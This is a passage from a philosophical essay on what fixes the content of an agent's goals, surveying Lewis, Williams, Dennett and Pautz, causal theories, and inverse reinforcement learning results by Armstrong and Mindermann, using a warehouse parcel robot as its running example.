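Hartry Field argued in 1975 that arbitrary choices of this kind can be harmless. Williams (2010) applies Field's argument to naturalness in *Reference magnetism and the reduction of reference* by imagining two theorists, Sensible Sandy and Crazy Cate. Sandy follows Lewis. Cate pairs each thing in the universe with a partner, and replaces each natural property with the property of having a partner that has it. On Cate's theory, "cat" applies to things whose partners are cats, and the name of a particular cat refers to something whose partner is that cat. These changes cancel out, so Sandy and Cate agree about when each sentence is true. If that is all we want from a theory of meaning, our preference for Sandy's theory is a convention, like driving on the left.

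Williams adds that some conventions are still better than others. Driving on the left and driving on the right are about equally good, but a rule that made everyone change sides at midday would be worse, because a single stopped watch could cause chaos. Cate's theory seems more like the midday rule, because it is needlessly complicated. To show that it is objectively more complicated, Williams considers measuring complexity in terms of natural properties, and defends this with Sider's idea that it is better to think in terms that match the structure of the world. A conventionalist who gives this answer still needs natural properties.

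Field's argument doesn't apply directly to Ruth and Stan, because they disagree about whole contents. A parcel in the canal in 2031 would satisfy the desire Stan ascribes to the robot, but not the one Ruth ascribes. Williams makes a similar point about generality. Wanting no suffering at all is different from wanting none in a certain region, so the choice between such contents probably isn't just a convention. A conventionalist could reply that we ascribe goals only to predict behaviour, which both interpretations do equally well. But then what the robot wants would be up to us, which is a much more radical claim than Field's about reference. If the same were true of people, it would be hard to explain how they could adopt a convention, since they would first need fairly definite intentions.

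Williams also describes a version of Lewis's theory that ranks contents by the length of their definitions in an improved form of English. We would first remove words such as "refers" and "believes", which the theory is supposed to explain, and clear up any confused terms. We would no longer have to define shoes and string in terms of quarks, and "at the bay" would rank well above "stowed".

The difficulty is that English draws some distinctions and not others. Suppose a community has a colour word that covers slightly bluer shades than "green" does. English has no short description of these shades, so the theory would say that their word means green and that they often misapply it. Williams deals with this by adding words for all the similar shades. He also imagines the Ectoplasmians, whose world is made of something quite unlike ours and who mostly talk about things English has no words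 for. He suggests that their words don't strictly refer to things, but do something similar. On this theory, whether being a spork is an especially eligible property also depends on whether we start with the English of 1900 or of 2000.

If we started with an improved version of Stan's language, "stowed" would rank higher. Williams accepts that the choice of a starting point may be purely conventional. He presents the theory as a fallback if no better account of eligibility works. The theory shows that we can rank contents without natural properties, but not that we can do so independently of interpreters, so it isn't a counterexample to Monopoly.

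### Laws without perfectly natural properties

Eddon and Meacham try to replace the perfectly natural properties in all of Lewis's theories. Their proposal has three steps:

1. Consider systems of laws in every possible language.
2. Find the system that does best by our actual standards of simplicity, informativeness and salience. A salient system is unified, useful and explanatory, which "Everything is F" is not.
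3. Take the properties that the predicates of this system stand for, and use them wherever Lewis used perfectly natural properties.

Eddon and Meacham call the properties on this list surrogates. The list depends on what the world is like as well as on us, which is an improvement on starting with English. Stan might prefer a physics full of dates, but they use our standards, and his physics would do badly by those standards.

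How much this dependence on us matters may be a question about the world. Lewis hoped that one system would be far ahead of its rivals by any standards of simplicity and informativeness. If he was right, Ruth's scientists and Stan's would end up with the same surrogates despite their different standards, which would be a good reply to Monopoly. But some standards are so strange that they would favour another system whatever the world is like. Excluding them requires explaining what is wrong with them apart from their being unlike ours.

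The proposal has other drawbacks. All the surrogates are properties that things in our world have, so Eddon and Meacham suggest denying that other possible worlds could contain fundamental properties that ours lacks. The surrogates from physics are also as far removed from bays and canals as mass and charge are, and Eddon and Meacham think reference may need a different set, which we could take from a theory like Williams's. The proposal may also be circular. They point out that we don't need surrogates to interpret the languages of the competing systems, because the meanings of those languages are stipulated. But our standards of simplicity and salience are facts about what we value, and if an interpretation has to settle what we value, we need the ranking before we can find the surrogates.

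### Kinds from the special sciences

We could also look for natural properties in sciences other than physics. Williams discusses the view that there are perfectly natural properties wherever we find laws, causes and objective similarities, including in geology and biology. We could combine this with Boyd's account of kinds. Loading bays tend to have raised platforms and wide doors because people build them to load trucks, and canals have banks and water for different reasons. No mechanism gives the bays of 2029 and the canals of 2031 a shared set of features. So we can say, without appealing to fundamental physics, that Stan groups together things that don't belong together.

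Stan could answer that, on his own notion of a mechanism, something does hold these bays and canals together. The obvious reply is that what causes what doesn't depend on his vocabulary. But this is realism about causes, and perhaps about the properties involved in them. Realists of this kind reject Monopoly only if "natural properties" means the properties of fundamental physics. Otherwise they accept the whole argument and believe in more natural properties than Lewis did.

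Williams is uncomfortable with this view, partly because we would still have to define artefacts and many everyday activities in terms of the sciences. Lewis's followers also tend to think that perfectly natural properties can vary independently, but it is hard to see how two physically identical things could differ in their chemistry. If psychology is one of the sciences, believing and wanting might themselves be natural relations, in which case we could no longer claim to explain goals in other terms. We could avoid that by accepting only physics, chemistry and biology, but stopping there would be hard to justify.

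### Real patterns

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, offers a way for a goal to be objective without being the only correct one. He considers pictures made of ten rows of ninety dots, on which a program prints five black bars and adds random noise. Sending someone a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If the bars are mostly intact, sending the rule for the bars and a list of exceptions takes fewer. According to Dennett, data contain a real pattern if there is a more efficient description of them than the dot-by-dot one, whether or not anyone can think of it.

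Suppose the parcel robot has made 900 turns, each either left or right. Listing them all takes 900 bits. If we already have a map of the warehouse and know where the pallets were, we might need only 200 bits (an invented number) to say that the robot wants parcels at the bay and takes the shortest open route. If it took nine wrong turns, we can identify each with 10 bits, which is enough to number 900 turns, so the total is 200 + 90 = 290 bits. Saying that the robot wants to make exactly the movements it makes saves nothing, because we would still have to list the movements.

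So there is an objective reason to prefer Ruth's interpretation to the empty one. Dennett notes that creatures with other senses or interests might notice patterns that we miss, and that these patterns would have been there all along. Compression therefore seems to rank some contents above others without appeal to natural properties, contrary to Monopoly, at least where the savings are too large for the choice of code to matter.

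But Stan's interpretation also saves many bits. If Ruth needs 30 more bits to express it in her code, it still takes only 320, and in Stan's code Ruth's interpretation would be the longer one. By Dennett's criterion, both have found a real pattern. Dennett accepts this sort of result. He thinks two people could ascribe substantially different beliefs to someone without there being any deeper fact about which was right. He can therefore accept Ranking and deny that ascriptions of goals have to pick out a single goal to be objective.

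Dennett may also need something like natural properties to tell useful patterns from useless ones. As McAllister observes, empirical data contain many patterns. Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity, abstract points that physicists have good reason to take seriously. He can define the centre of the smallest sphere that contains every sock he has ever lost just as precisely, but nobody has any use for it. He says we call the good abstractions real because we think they help to represent real forces, "natural" properties and the like. He puts "natural" in quotation marks but doesn't explain here how to do without the word.

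Others have developed the idea in opposite directions. Millhouse (2021) proposes a more strongly realist criterion, on which a physical system is a good instance of a pattern if a short program can interpret it as having that pattern. This might count against Stan's dates, but only if the program's language doesn't favour them. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction of the manifest image*, connects real patterns with theories of how the brain compresses and predicts sensory input, and reaches the more Kantian conclusion that the everyday world represents structure in sensory data.

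Accepting both patterns as real becomes a problem if the robot changes. Say an engineer gives it a new sensor that can tell a real loading bay from a canal that looks exactly like one, and its credences and values otherwise stay the same. The robot discovers that the place at the end of the corridor is still the bay. If Ruth is right, it will go on delivering parcels there, but if Stan is right, it will set off to look for the canal. Both interpretations compress everything the old robot would have done, so the engineer can't work out which behavior to expect just from knowing that each describes a real pattern.

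## Reasons, experience and causes as substitutes for naturalness

The engineer could also argue that we should interpret the robot as expecting a loading bay at the end of the corridor tomorrow, because a reasonable robot would expect one. The place has been a loading bay every day so far, which is good evidence that it will be one tomorrow. This argument refers to what the evidence supports, but not to natural properties. If it works, it refutes Monopoly, the premise that only natural properties can rank contents independently of our interests. Other philosophers hope to replace naturalness with conscious experience, or with the causes and functions of inner states.

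### The most reasonable interpretation

In *The Metaphysics of Representation*, Williams (2020) holds that the correct interpretation of an agent is the one that makes it most rational, given its perceptual evidence and its dispositions to act. He means both structural and substantive rationality. Structural rationality concerns how attitudes fit together. For example, beliefs should be consistent, and an agent should take the means to its ends. Substantive rationality is responding to reasons, by believing what the evidence supports and wanting what there is reason to want.

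Perverse interpretations usually ascribe attitudes that are coherent but poorly supported by the person's reasons. Pautz (2021), in *Varieties of Interpretationism about Belief and Desire*, illustrates this with Sally, an early human without a language, who sees a ripe tomato and picks it. Picking it would make sense if she believed that it was a chunk of mud and wanted to eat mud. But what she sees gives her reason to believe that something red and round is there, and she has no reason to want to eat mud. Similarly, the politician who is almost sure that hellfire surrounds her has perfectly coherent attitudes, but nothing she has seen supports them.

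Williams's proposal is close to Lewis's principle of humanity, except that Lewis relied on what we find reasonable. Williams relies instead on facts about which beliefs a given body of evidence would justify, and which actions given beliefs and desires would justify. He takes these facts as basic, alongside the physical facts, and doesn't try to reduce them to anything else.

### Perception and action first

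We need to know what an agent's evidence is before we can ask what it supports. Williams uses functions to explain what the evidence is. A thermostat contains a strip of two metals that bends as the temperature changes. It can keep a room at a steady temperature only if each degree of bending responds to a particular range of temperatures. Responding in this way is therefore the strip's function, and on Williams's view the bent strip represents the temperature. Similarly, a state of Sally's visual system represents something red and round if its function is to respond to such things, and a state of her motor system represents a movement of her hand if its function is to produce that movement. The parcel robot's cameras might represent a flat grey surface, and its steering might represent a left turn.

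Williams doesn't think this account works for beliefs and desires. Sally may believe, on good evidence, that her garden wall will be standing tomorrow. If the wall falls down in the night, her belief was false, but nothing in her malfunctioned. Harry's desire for world peace goes unsatisfied because he has little influence, not because his mind is faulty. So Williams uses functions only for what comes in through perception and goes out through action, and uses rationality to interpret the states in between.

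### Green, grue and good explanations

Someone who has seen many green emeralds could explain this by supposing that all emeralds are green, or that they are all grue. In *The Metaphysics of Representation*, Williams argues that properties like grue are "impotent", meaning unfit for genuine explanations. An interpretation that attributes theories with such properties to an agent makes her out to be a worse reasoner, so it is incorrect. On this account, a preference for natural contents follows from the demand for reasonable beliefs, so we don't need to add it as a separate constraint.

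Imogen Dickie tests the argument with an imaginary world where Sally sees several red balls turn upwards and concludes that all red balls do. The balls turn because a demon hits them with a tennis racket whenever it likes. Redness explains nothing in this world, so Dickie argues that Sally would be no more reasonable if she were thinking about redness than if she were thinking about some twisted variant of it. Yet she can surely think about the ball she is watching. Williams (2021), in *Reply to Critics*, answers that Sally's explanation is false but still good, because it is simple, it predicts what she has seen, and redness is the right sort of property to appear in an explanation.

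To say this, Williams has to hold that a property's fitness for explanation doesn't vary from world to world. He gives naturalness as an example of such a characteristic. If fitness for explanation is naturalness, he has explained why interpreters should prefer natural contents, but he still needs some properties to be more natural than others. He could instead treat it as a basic fact about evidence that green emeralds support "all emeralds are green" and not "all emeralds are grue". This avoids ranking properties, but it leaves him with many basic facts about which hypotheses the evidence supports and no account of what those facts have in common.

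The argument also applies only to concepts that we use to explain things. Pautz asks what makes Sally's inner word for "plus" stand for addition rather than something like quaddition. Sally doesn't use "plus" to explain what she observes, so it is unclear how the demand for good explanations could help. Desires raise the same difficulty. If the robot expects the bay to turn into a canal in 2030, we can criticise its reasoning. But a desire for parcels at the bay before 2030 and in the canal afterwards doesn't explain anything, so we can't criticise it as a bad explanation. To exclude it, Williams needs facts about what there is reason to want.

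### Wicked and alien agents

Such facts would deal with the perverse interpretations of the robot quite well. There is no reason to want parcels in a canal at any time, since water ruins them. This counts against (b), on which the robot's desire switches to the canal in 2030, and (d), on which it wants parcels in the canal and mistakes the bay for it. The false belief in (d) also conflicts with the evidence from its cameras. There is no reason to want certain turns of the wheels for their own sake, which counts against (c).

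But there is little reason to want parcels at a loading bay for its own sake either. A parcel at a bay is useful because a truck will take it to a customer. To interpret the robot as being as reasonable as possible, we should perhaps say that it wants customers to get their goods and uses the bay as a means. Most people would hesitate to ascribe that goal to a machine that has never had any information about customers.

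Wicked agents raise the same problem. Suppose a man empties a pensioner's bank account. He may want her money and not care what happens to her, or he may want to keep it safe for her because he believes a thief is after it. The second interpretation gives him better desires, but also a belief for which he has no evidence. Pautz's review of the book points out that the correct interpretation need only minimise irrationality, not eliminate it. If the man would go on spending the money after learning that there was no thief, we can conclude that he wanted it for himself.

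It is harder to say what a malicious person wants for people he can never affect or hear about. Fit with his behaviour leaves this open, and wishing them well is more reasonable than wishing them harm. The theory therefore seems to imply that someone who is malicious to everyone he meets wishes these other people well. Williams could reply that treating people so differently is arbitrary, which makes the mixture less reasonable than consistent malice. But then he has to say how much arbitrariness a good wish can outweigh, which is another trade-off that nobody has specified.

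We may not know what would be reasonable for agents unlike us. Williams says that predicting an alien psychology would require an account of alien rationality, or one that assumes nothing about the kind of mind involved, and that neither is readily available. Siantonas (2023), in *Knowledge and Content*, notes that Williams stays mostly neutral about the details of rationality, and proposes a different standard, on which the correct interpretation is the one that gives an agent the best dispositions to acquire knowledge. Because this standard considers only beliefs, it doesn't tempt us to ascribe better motives to the thief than he has, but it also gives us no direct objection to saying that the robot wants parcels in the canal after 2030.

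Williams's theory also requires facts about reasons that don't depend on the interpreter. In *Normative Reference Magnets*, Williams combines the theory with assumptions about what is right and wrong to explain why the concept of moral wrongness has such a stable reference. Someone who doubts that there are objective facts about such matters will find them no less contentious than natural properties. Stan, who thinks in terms of stowed parcels, may also have his own word in place of "reasonable", and (b) may do very well by its standards. We would then have to explain why reasonableness in our sense determines what the robot wants. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) discusses a similar case of two communities with rival evaluative vocabularies, including the proposal that one community's words may stand for more natural properties. A defender of Williams who gave that answer would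 still need to rank properties by naturalness.

### Hidden differences

Williams originally required each of an agent's beliefs to correspond to a separate inner state. Pautz objects that this makes beliefs depend on the wrong things. He imagines an early human with a twin who has the same experiences and behavioral dispositions, but whose brain is a network that doesn't divide into separate states for separate beliefs. If someone switched between the two kinds of brain every hour, he would never notice. Yet Williams's requirement implies that he would keep losing all his beliefs and getting them back, which is hard to accept.

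Williams concedes the point and now says that an agent's internal organisation determines what kind of interpretation suits it. If it thinks in something like sentences, we should assign contents to the parts of those sentences, but another agent might think in something like maps. He still rejects Pautz's stronger claim that beliefs depend only on experience, behaviour and other facts near the surface. A creature that found all its responses in an enormous look-up table would be "as dumb as a toaster", however sensibly it behaved. So on Williams's view, a robot that looked up every turn in a table might make all the same deliveries as ours without having the goal in (a).

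### Experience before interpretation

Pautz mainly objects that Williams neglects consciousness. A brain could form by chance in empty space and go through all the states that Sally's brain goes through when she looks at the tomato. Pautz thinks this brain would have the same experience as Sally, and therefore the same reason to believe that something round was there. But no part of it has the function of responding to round things, so on Williams's theory it has no such reason.

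Williams replies that only a system with the purpose of forming true beliefs can have reasons for belief, and this brain has no purpose. He admits that he has to try not to think of it as representing anything. In *Responses to Mendelovici, Pautz, and Byrne*, Papineau shares the intuition that a brain in a vat is mistaken about something, but doubts that we need contents fixed by experience to explain it.

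Pautz's own theory, in *Consciousness Meets Lewisian Interpretation Theory* (2021), starts with experience. An agent's brain states determine which colours, shapes and movements it is conscious of. Pautz holds that being conscious of something is a relation that can't be reduced to causes, functions or anything else physical. Experiences provide reasons. Seeing a rock fly towards him gives Karl a reason to believe it is coming, and pain gives him a reason to want the pain to stop. The best interpretation of Karl is the one on which he is most rational, given these reasons and his dispositions to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* describes a growing family of theories that give consciousness this kind of central role.

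Pautz argues that physical relations can't settle how things look to someone. On an imaginary planet, every black object has a red object sealed inside it, and every white object has a green one. A fast chemical process keeps the inner and outer colours correlated. When Karl looks at a black object, his visual state tracks both the outer black and the inner red, in slightly different ways. Nothing physical seems to single out one of these relations as the one that determines how the object looks to him. But Karl's experience can't be indeterminate between looking black and looking red, so Pautz concludes that something other than tracking must settle which it is.

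Pautz describes a Robot Karl, which works much as Karl does but isn't conscious of anything. He thinks many interpretations of its supposed perceptions, beliefs and desires, taken together, would tie for best. If the parcel robot has no experiences, it has no reasons of the kind Pautz relies on. We could still require its attitudes to be structurally rational, but the perverse interpretations meet that requirement. On this view, it would not be a fact that the robot wants parcels at the bay, however reliably it delivers them there.

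The planet example shows only that a state can be indeterminate between two things that always occur together, such as the black and the red, or perhaps a loading bay and the pattern of light that reaches the robot's cameras. It doesn't show that the robot's goal is indeterminate between the bay and a canal. Pautz also relies on naturalness when he interprets conscious agents. He says that Karl's experiences give him more reason to believe that emeralds are green than that they are grue, because green is more natural, and he chooses addition over its deviant rivals for the same reason. If naturalness can favour the ordinary interpretation of Karl, it is unclear why it can't favour the ordinary interpretation of the robot.

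If the robot is conscious and has the experience of seeing a dry platform, the theory excludes (d). The theory needs the help of naturalness to exclude the version of (b) on which the robot expects the bay to become a canal. Whether it excludes (c) depends on what the robot's experiences give it reason to want. If the robot feels pleasure whenever it turns its wheels, and nothing when it delivers a parcel, (c) might even be right.

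Pautz has another way to exclude (b). He thinks a creature without a language can't have beliefs about large exact numbers. Suppose Karl has no language, but a hidden mechanism makes him wave his arms whenever there are exactly 167 shells in front of him. His experience gives him no more reason to believe there are 167 shells than 168, so no interpretation that mentions an exact number is best. A robot without a language might similarly be unable to have a desire about the year 2030. Williams disagrees. He imagines a creature that remembers each sheep it sees enter a pen and closes the gate after the eleventh. With a much better memory, it could count much higher in the same way. The parcel robot has a clock that counts the days, so Williams's reply seems to apply to it.

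Pautz accepts that conscious experience is mysterious. His theory also means we can't tell whether a machine has definite goals without first finding out whether it is conscious, which is at least as hard as finding out which properties are natural.

### What causes a state and what it is for

Causal theories don't need consciousness or facts about reasons. The simplest holds that a state represents whatever regularly causes it. But a cow on a dark night can cause someone to think "horse", and the theory must count this as a mistake rather than as evidence that the thought means "horse or cow". Jerry Fodor's solution was that cows cause the thought only because horses do, whereas horses would still cause it if cows didn't. Others, including Ruth Millikan, Fred Dretske and Karen Neander, appeal to functions, which often derive from a history of selection. On such a theory, a state represents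 what evolution selected it to detect, even if other things sometimes trigger it.

Natural selection often leaves the content of a mental state open. Frogs snap at small dark moving things, and this helped their ancestors survive because most of those things were flies. If a frog snaps at a passing pebble, it may have mistaken the pebble for a fly, or it may have correctly detected something small, dark and moving, and its evolutionary history fits both descriptions.

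A history of selection would exclude two of the perverse interpretations of the parcel robot. Suppose the manufacturer tried many designs and kept the ones that got parcels to the bay. Two designs that moved quite differently could both succeed, so the function of the steering is to get parcels to the bay, not to make particular movements. This excludes (c). The state that guides the steering has the function of responding to the bay, so it doesn't represent a canal, which excludes (d).

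History doesn't exclude (b). All the tests took place before 2030, so every parcel that reached the bay was also stowed, in Stan's sense, and the manufacturer kept the designs that got parcels stowed. We could also consider what would cause the robot's states in other circumstances, but a canal that looked exactly like the bay would affect its cameras in the same way. The state would then represent a bay or a canal that looks like one, and the robot could never mistake one for the other.

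Williams makes a more general version of this point in reply to David Chalmers, who suggested that the content of perception might exclude perverse interpretations without appeal to substantive rationality. If we give everything a partner, as Crazy Cate did, we can call two things "near*" each other when their partners are near each other. Whenever two things are near each other, some two things are near* each other. So if an inner symbol has the function of responding to cases of nearness, it also has the function of responding to cases of nearness*. We could also define a relation that agrees with nearness wherever the agent and its ancestors have ever been, and differs from it everywhere else. Williams thinks that functions probably couldn't distinguish this relation from nearness.

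These theories also make goals depend on the past. If a perfect copy of the parcel robot came together by chance, it would have no history of selection and therefore no goals, although we could predict its behaviour just as well. Williams partly avoids this for the thermostat by deriving the strip's function from what it contributes to the thermostat's present abilities. But we can describe those abilities in Stan's vocabulary as well as in ours.

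### Lewis's rejoinder about causation

The obvious response is that the successful designs got the manufacturer's approval because the parcels were at the bay, not because they were stowed. Lewis expected his opponents to appeal to causes in this way, and replied "If so my case is made", because he thought causation itself depends on natural properties.

Lewis's account of causation relies on natural properties in two ways. First, causation involves laws of nature, and Lewis used natural properties to distinguish laws from other truths. Second, he held that, roughly, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. To find out whether the second would still have happened, we consider a possible world that is a duplicate of ours until about the time of the first event. For Lewis, two things are duplicates if they share their perfectly natural properties.

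His third reason concerns events. When butter melts in a hot skillet, the rapid motion of the skillet's molecules causes the melting. A second supposed event is the skillet's having whatever plays the role of heat, which is molecular motion in our world but might be a special fluid in another. The two occur under different conditions, so they can't be the same event. But it seems absurd to count both as causes, just as it does with the stresses in a glass and its fragility. Lewis concludes that the second isn't a genuine event, because the property it involves is too unnatural. He could say the same about a parcel's being stowed in 2029.

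A causal theorist can reject Lewis's account of causation and take causes as basic. This answers the first two reasons, but the third is harder to answer. If the parcel's being at the bay in 2029 and its being stowed in 2029 are one event under two descriptions, which is how Davidson thought about events, we can't tell from the fact that this event caused the manufacturer to approve the design which description gives the content of the robot's goal. If they are two events, we need to explain why only one was a cause. Either way, the theorist has to treat being at the bay as causally relevant and being stowed as irrelevant. Lewis's rejoinder succeeds to that extent, although the distinction needn't derive from fundamental physics as his does.

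Lewis's way of drawing the distinction may exclude too much. He ruled out fragility as a cause because it is too disjunctive and depends too much on things outside the glass. Loading bays also come in many shapes and materials, and a platform is a loading bay partly because of what people do there with trucks, so by the same standard a parcel's being at a loading bay probably doesn't cause anything. On a causal theory that adopted this standard, the robot's goal would have to concern concrete surfaces and their edges. Lewis avoids this result because he doubts that the constraint on content is causal, and requires contents only to be natural enough.

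The rejoinder also affects Williams's theory, which relies on functions to specify what an agent perceives. If the function of the robot's cameras is as much to detect stowed parcels as to detect parcels at the bay, we don't yet know what the robot's evidence is, so we can't say what it would be reasonable for it to believe.

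## Simplicity assumptions when goals are inferred from a machine's behaviour

Philosophers haven't agreed on how to rank contents, but engineers who infer goals from behaviour still need a rule for choosing among the goals that fit. An obvious rule is to prefer the simplest. Simplicity looks less contentious than natural properties or facts about reasons, because we can measure it by the length of a computer program. But the measurement depends on the choice of programming language, and even in a sensible language some absurd interpretations are among the simplest.

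### Inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a machine receives a numerical reward after each action and learns to maximise the total. It learns a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each state the machine can be in. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a policy, or a record of actions, and looks for a reward function that would explain it. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who wrote about the problem in 2000, wanted to model how people and animals learn and to build machines that behave successfully. They thought a reward function often describes behaviour more compactly than a policy does. A reward for delivering parcels to the loading bay would also still apply in a warehouse with a different layout, where a list of turns would be useless.

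Many reward functions explain the same policy. In an example from *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025), an agent that moves from A to B may like B or dislike A. Similarly, if we gave the parcel robot 5 extra points whenever it entered the short corridor and took them away when it left, the total for every completed trip would stay the same, and so would the best route. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that, on a standard model of slightly random choice, behaviour determines the reward only up to adjustments of this kind. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that we can also change the rewards for anything the agent has no chance of doing.

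More evidence removes some of this ambiguity. If the robot works in several warehouses, fewer reward functions explain what it does in all of them. *Learning from Failures* (2025) uses a system's failures to narrow down the candidates. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) aims only to find a reward that would make a player respond to others roughly as the true reward would, and shows that a single pair of policies is sometimes too little evidence even for this.

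Most methods for inferring goals from behaviour assume that the agent is at least roughly rational. For example, Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin.

### A planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption that the agent is rational. They treat its behaviour as the result of a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the agent's competence and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. They suppose the observer already knows the environment and the whole policy, to set aside problems of evidence.

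Suppose that the parcel robot has two states, in which it sees that the short corridor is clear or that it is blocked, and two actions, taking the short corridor or the long one. Its policy is to take the short corridor when it is clear and the long one when it isn't. Here are four reward functions:

| State and action | Punctual parcels | Exactly these movements | The negated reward | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
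| Clear, short | 10 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Clear, long | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blocked, short | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blocked, long | 6 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

A greedy planner, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, produces the robot's policy from the reward for punctual parcels. That is the sensible interpretation. Armstrong and Mindermann call three other pairs degenerate:

- a greedy planner with the reward for exactly these movements
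- an anti-greedy planner, which always takes the action with the lowest reward, with the negated reward
- an indifferent planner, which produces this policy whatever the reward is, with a reward of zero

The greedy pair is interpretation (c), on which the robot wants to make exactly the movements it makes. The other two depend on the freedom to choose a planner. Every reward function is then compatible with every policy, because some planner always turns that reward function into that policy.

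Lewis's argument about swapping worlds keeps the agent rational and changes what it believes and wants, whereas the argument here keeps the facts about the environment fixed and changes the agent's rationality. Lewis's definition of fit excludes the anti-greedy planner, which always does what is worst by its own standards. But people make mistakes, and an observer who allows for them has to decide which actions are mistakes. Someone who smokes while trying to give up, for example, may want to smoke or may be acting against her own wishes.

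The consequences can be serious if a machine acts on what it infers. Suppose an assistant must choose between two options for someone, and her reward for each could be anything from −1 to 1. If the assistant picks one outright, she may get −1 when the other option would have given her 1, a loss of 2. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 1, and no strategy can guarantee a smaller one. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general result that, whatever such an assistant does, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the worst possible loss.

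A common assumption about planners, called Boltzmann rationality, is that the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βR), where R is the action's reward and β measures how rational the agent is. Suppose the robot takes the short corridor three times as often as the long one. Then the reward for the short corridor must be higher by ln 3, or about 1.1, if β is 1, and lower by the same amount if β is −1. So we can infer from the frequencies that the robot prefers the short corridor only if we assume that β is positive.

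How much an observer can learn depends heavily on this kind of assumption. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider someone who is still discovering what she likes, such as a viewer trying different genres of film. If we assume only that she eventually does about as well as if she had always chosen the best option, we can work out which option is best, but we can't in general recover how much she values the others. If we assume that her choices approach Boltzmann rationality, we can also estimate the rest of the reward function, once we fix its total.

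### Simplicity and degenerate pairs

Occam's razor suggests choosing the simplest compatible pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something. Their argument that this doesn't help has three steps:

1. Every compatible pair produces the policy when we apply its planner to its reward. So a program for the simplest pair, plus a short instruction to apply one to the other, is a program for the policy.
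2. We can build each degenerate pair from the policy with a few more instructions, such as "give a reward of 1 for whatever this program would do".
3. So each degenerate pair is at most slightly more complex than the simplest compatible pair.

For example, using invented numbers, suppose that the simplest pair takes 1,000 bits, applying its planner to its reward takes 20, and building a degenerate pair from the policy takes 30. The policy then takes at most 1,020 bits and the degenerate pair at most 1,050. Reversing both the planner and the reward in the sensible pair, which gives a robot that hates punctual parcels and always does what it likes least, also adds only a few bits.

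This undermines one objection to interpretation (c), that it saves no length because we would have to list the robot's movements. We can use the robot's control program instead of the list. If that program computes the shortest open route to the bay, (c) is short because of (a), but a measure of length doesn't reflect this.

The argument shows that the degenerate pairs are close to the simplest, but not that the sensible pair is much more complex. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is for people. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A planner for human beings has to specify the exact size of biases like this. People also disagree about what is rational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. Someone's policy doesn't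 determine whose judgement to use, so a pair that matches one of these judgements contains information that the policy doesn't. The parcel robot may be different. If its engineers gave it a simple planner and a simple goal, the sensible pair could be as short as any other, and Occam's razor would not distinguish between the shortest pairs.

Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude the indifferent planner, which runs about as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex doesn't help either, because we could combine two degenerate pairs, treating the robot as indifferent when the corridor is clear and greedy when it is blocked.

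Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People often agree about what others want, so they must share some of these assumptions. This is close to Lewis's principle of humanity, which also relies on standards that we can't infer from behaviour.

Looking inside an agent may help to identify its planner. Suppose Alice holds a full house at poker and calls. She may want Bob's money and judge from the cards that his hand is weak. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and infer from his confidence that his hand is strong. If we could read Alice's algorithm, we could check whether it uses the cards or Bob's behaviour to estimate her chances. But as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, this works only if the variable called "cards" really represents cards.

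### The choice of language

A program's length depends on the language we write it in, but for any two general-purpose languages, there is a number c such that no object's Kolmogorov complexity differs between them by more than c. This is because we can run a program from one language in the other by putting an interpreter in front of it, and the interpreter's length doesn't depend on the object.

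The constant can be as large as we like, and this allows us to reverse any finite ranking. Suppose that, in language L, goal A takes 1,000 bits, goal B takes 1,500 and goal C takes 3,000. We can define a new language as follows:

- The program "1" outputs C, "01" outputs B, and "001" outputs A.
- If a program starts with three zeros, the rest of it runs as a program in L.

The new language can do everything that L can. But C now has a complexity of 1, B of 2 and A of 3, since every other program that outputs anything has at least four symbols. The same construction works for any number of goals in any order. This is consistent with invariance, because any interpreter for the new language that is written in L has to contain descriptions of the three goals, so c is at least 2,999.

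Once we fix two languages, however, they rank goals the same way when the difference in complexity is large. If one goal is more complex than another by more than 2c in the first language, it is also more complex in the second. A short dictionary translates between Ruth's language and Stan's, which has the word "stowed", so c is small. Both languages therefore rank a goal that takes a million bits to list as more complex than either of the goals Ruth and Stan ascribe to the robot. But the same dictionary turns Ruth's goal into Stan's, so those two goals differ too little in complexity for invariance to settle which is simpler.

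Choosing a language for ranking contents is therefore much like choosing which properties are natural. When Lewis suggests that natural properties have short definitions, he already assumes a language whose basic words stand for the perfectly natural ones. A realist about naturalness can say that this language is the right one, but without realism we have no reason to call Stan's wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann note that what counts as a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem.

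Even the right language would not exclude the degenerate pairs, because the argument requires only a language in which a few operations, such as finding the largest of several numbers, have short programs. A natural vocabulary might give us a reason to prefer (a) to (b), the interpretation on which the robot wants parcels in the canal after 2030, but not a reason to prefer either to the interpretation on which the robot has no preferences.

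Recent methods also depend on a vocabulary. Shehab and colleagues consider rewards that change over time. Citing Occam's razor, they choose a reward function that explains the policy with as few changes as possible, and they prove that their algorithm always finds one. What counts as a change depends on how we describe the states, so the rule may fail to exclude goals like (b), even though it seems made for that. If we record whether a parcel is stowed, the reward in (b) stays constant and the reward in (a) changes once.

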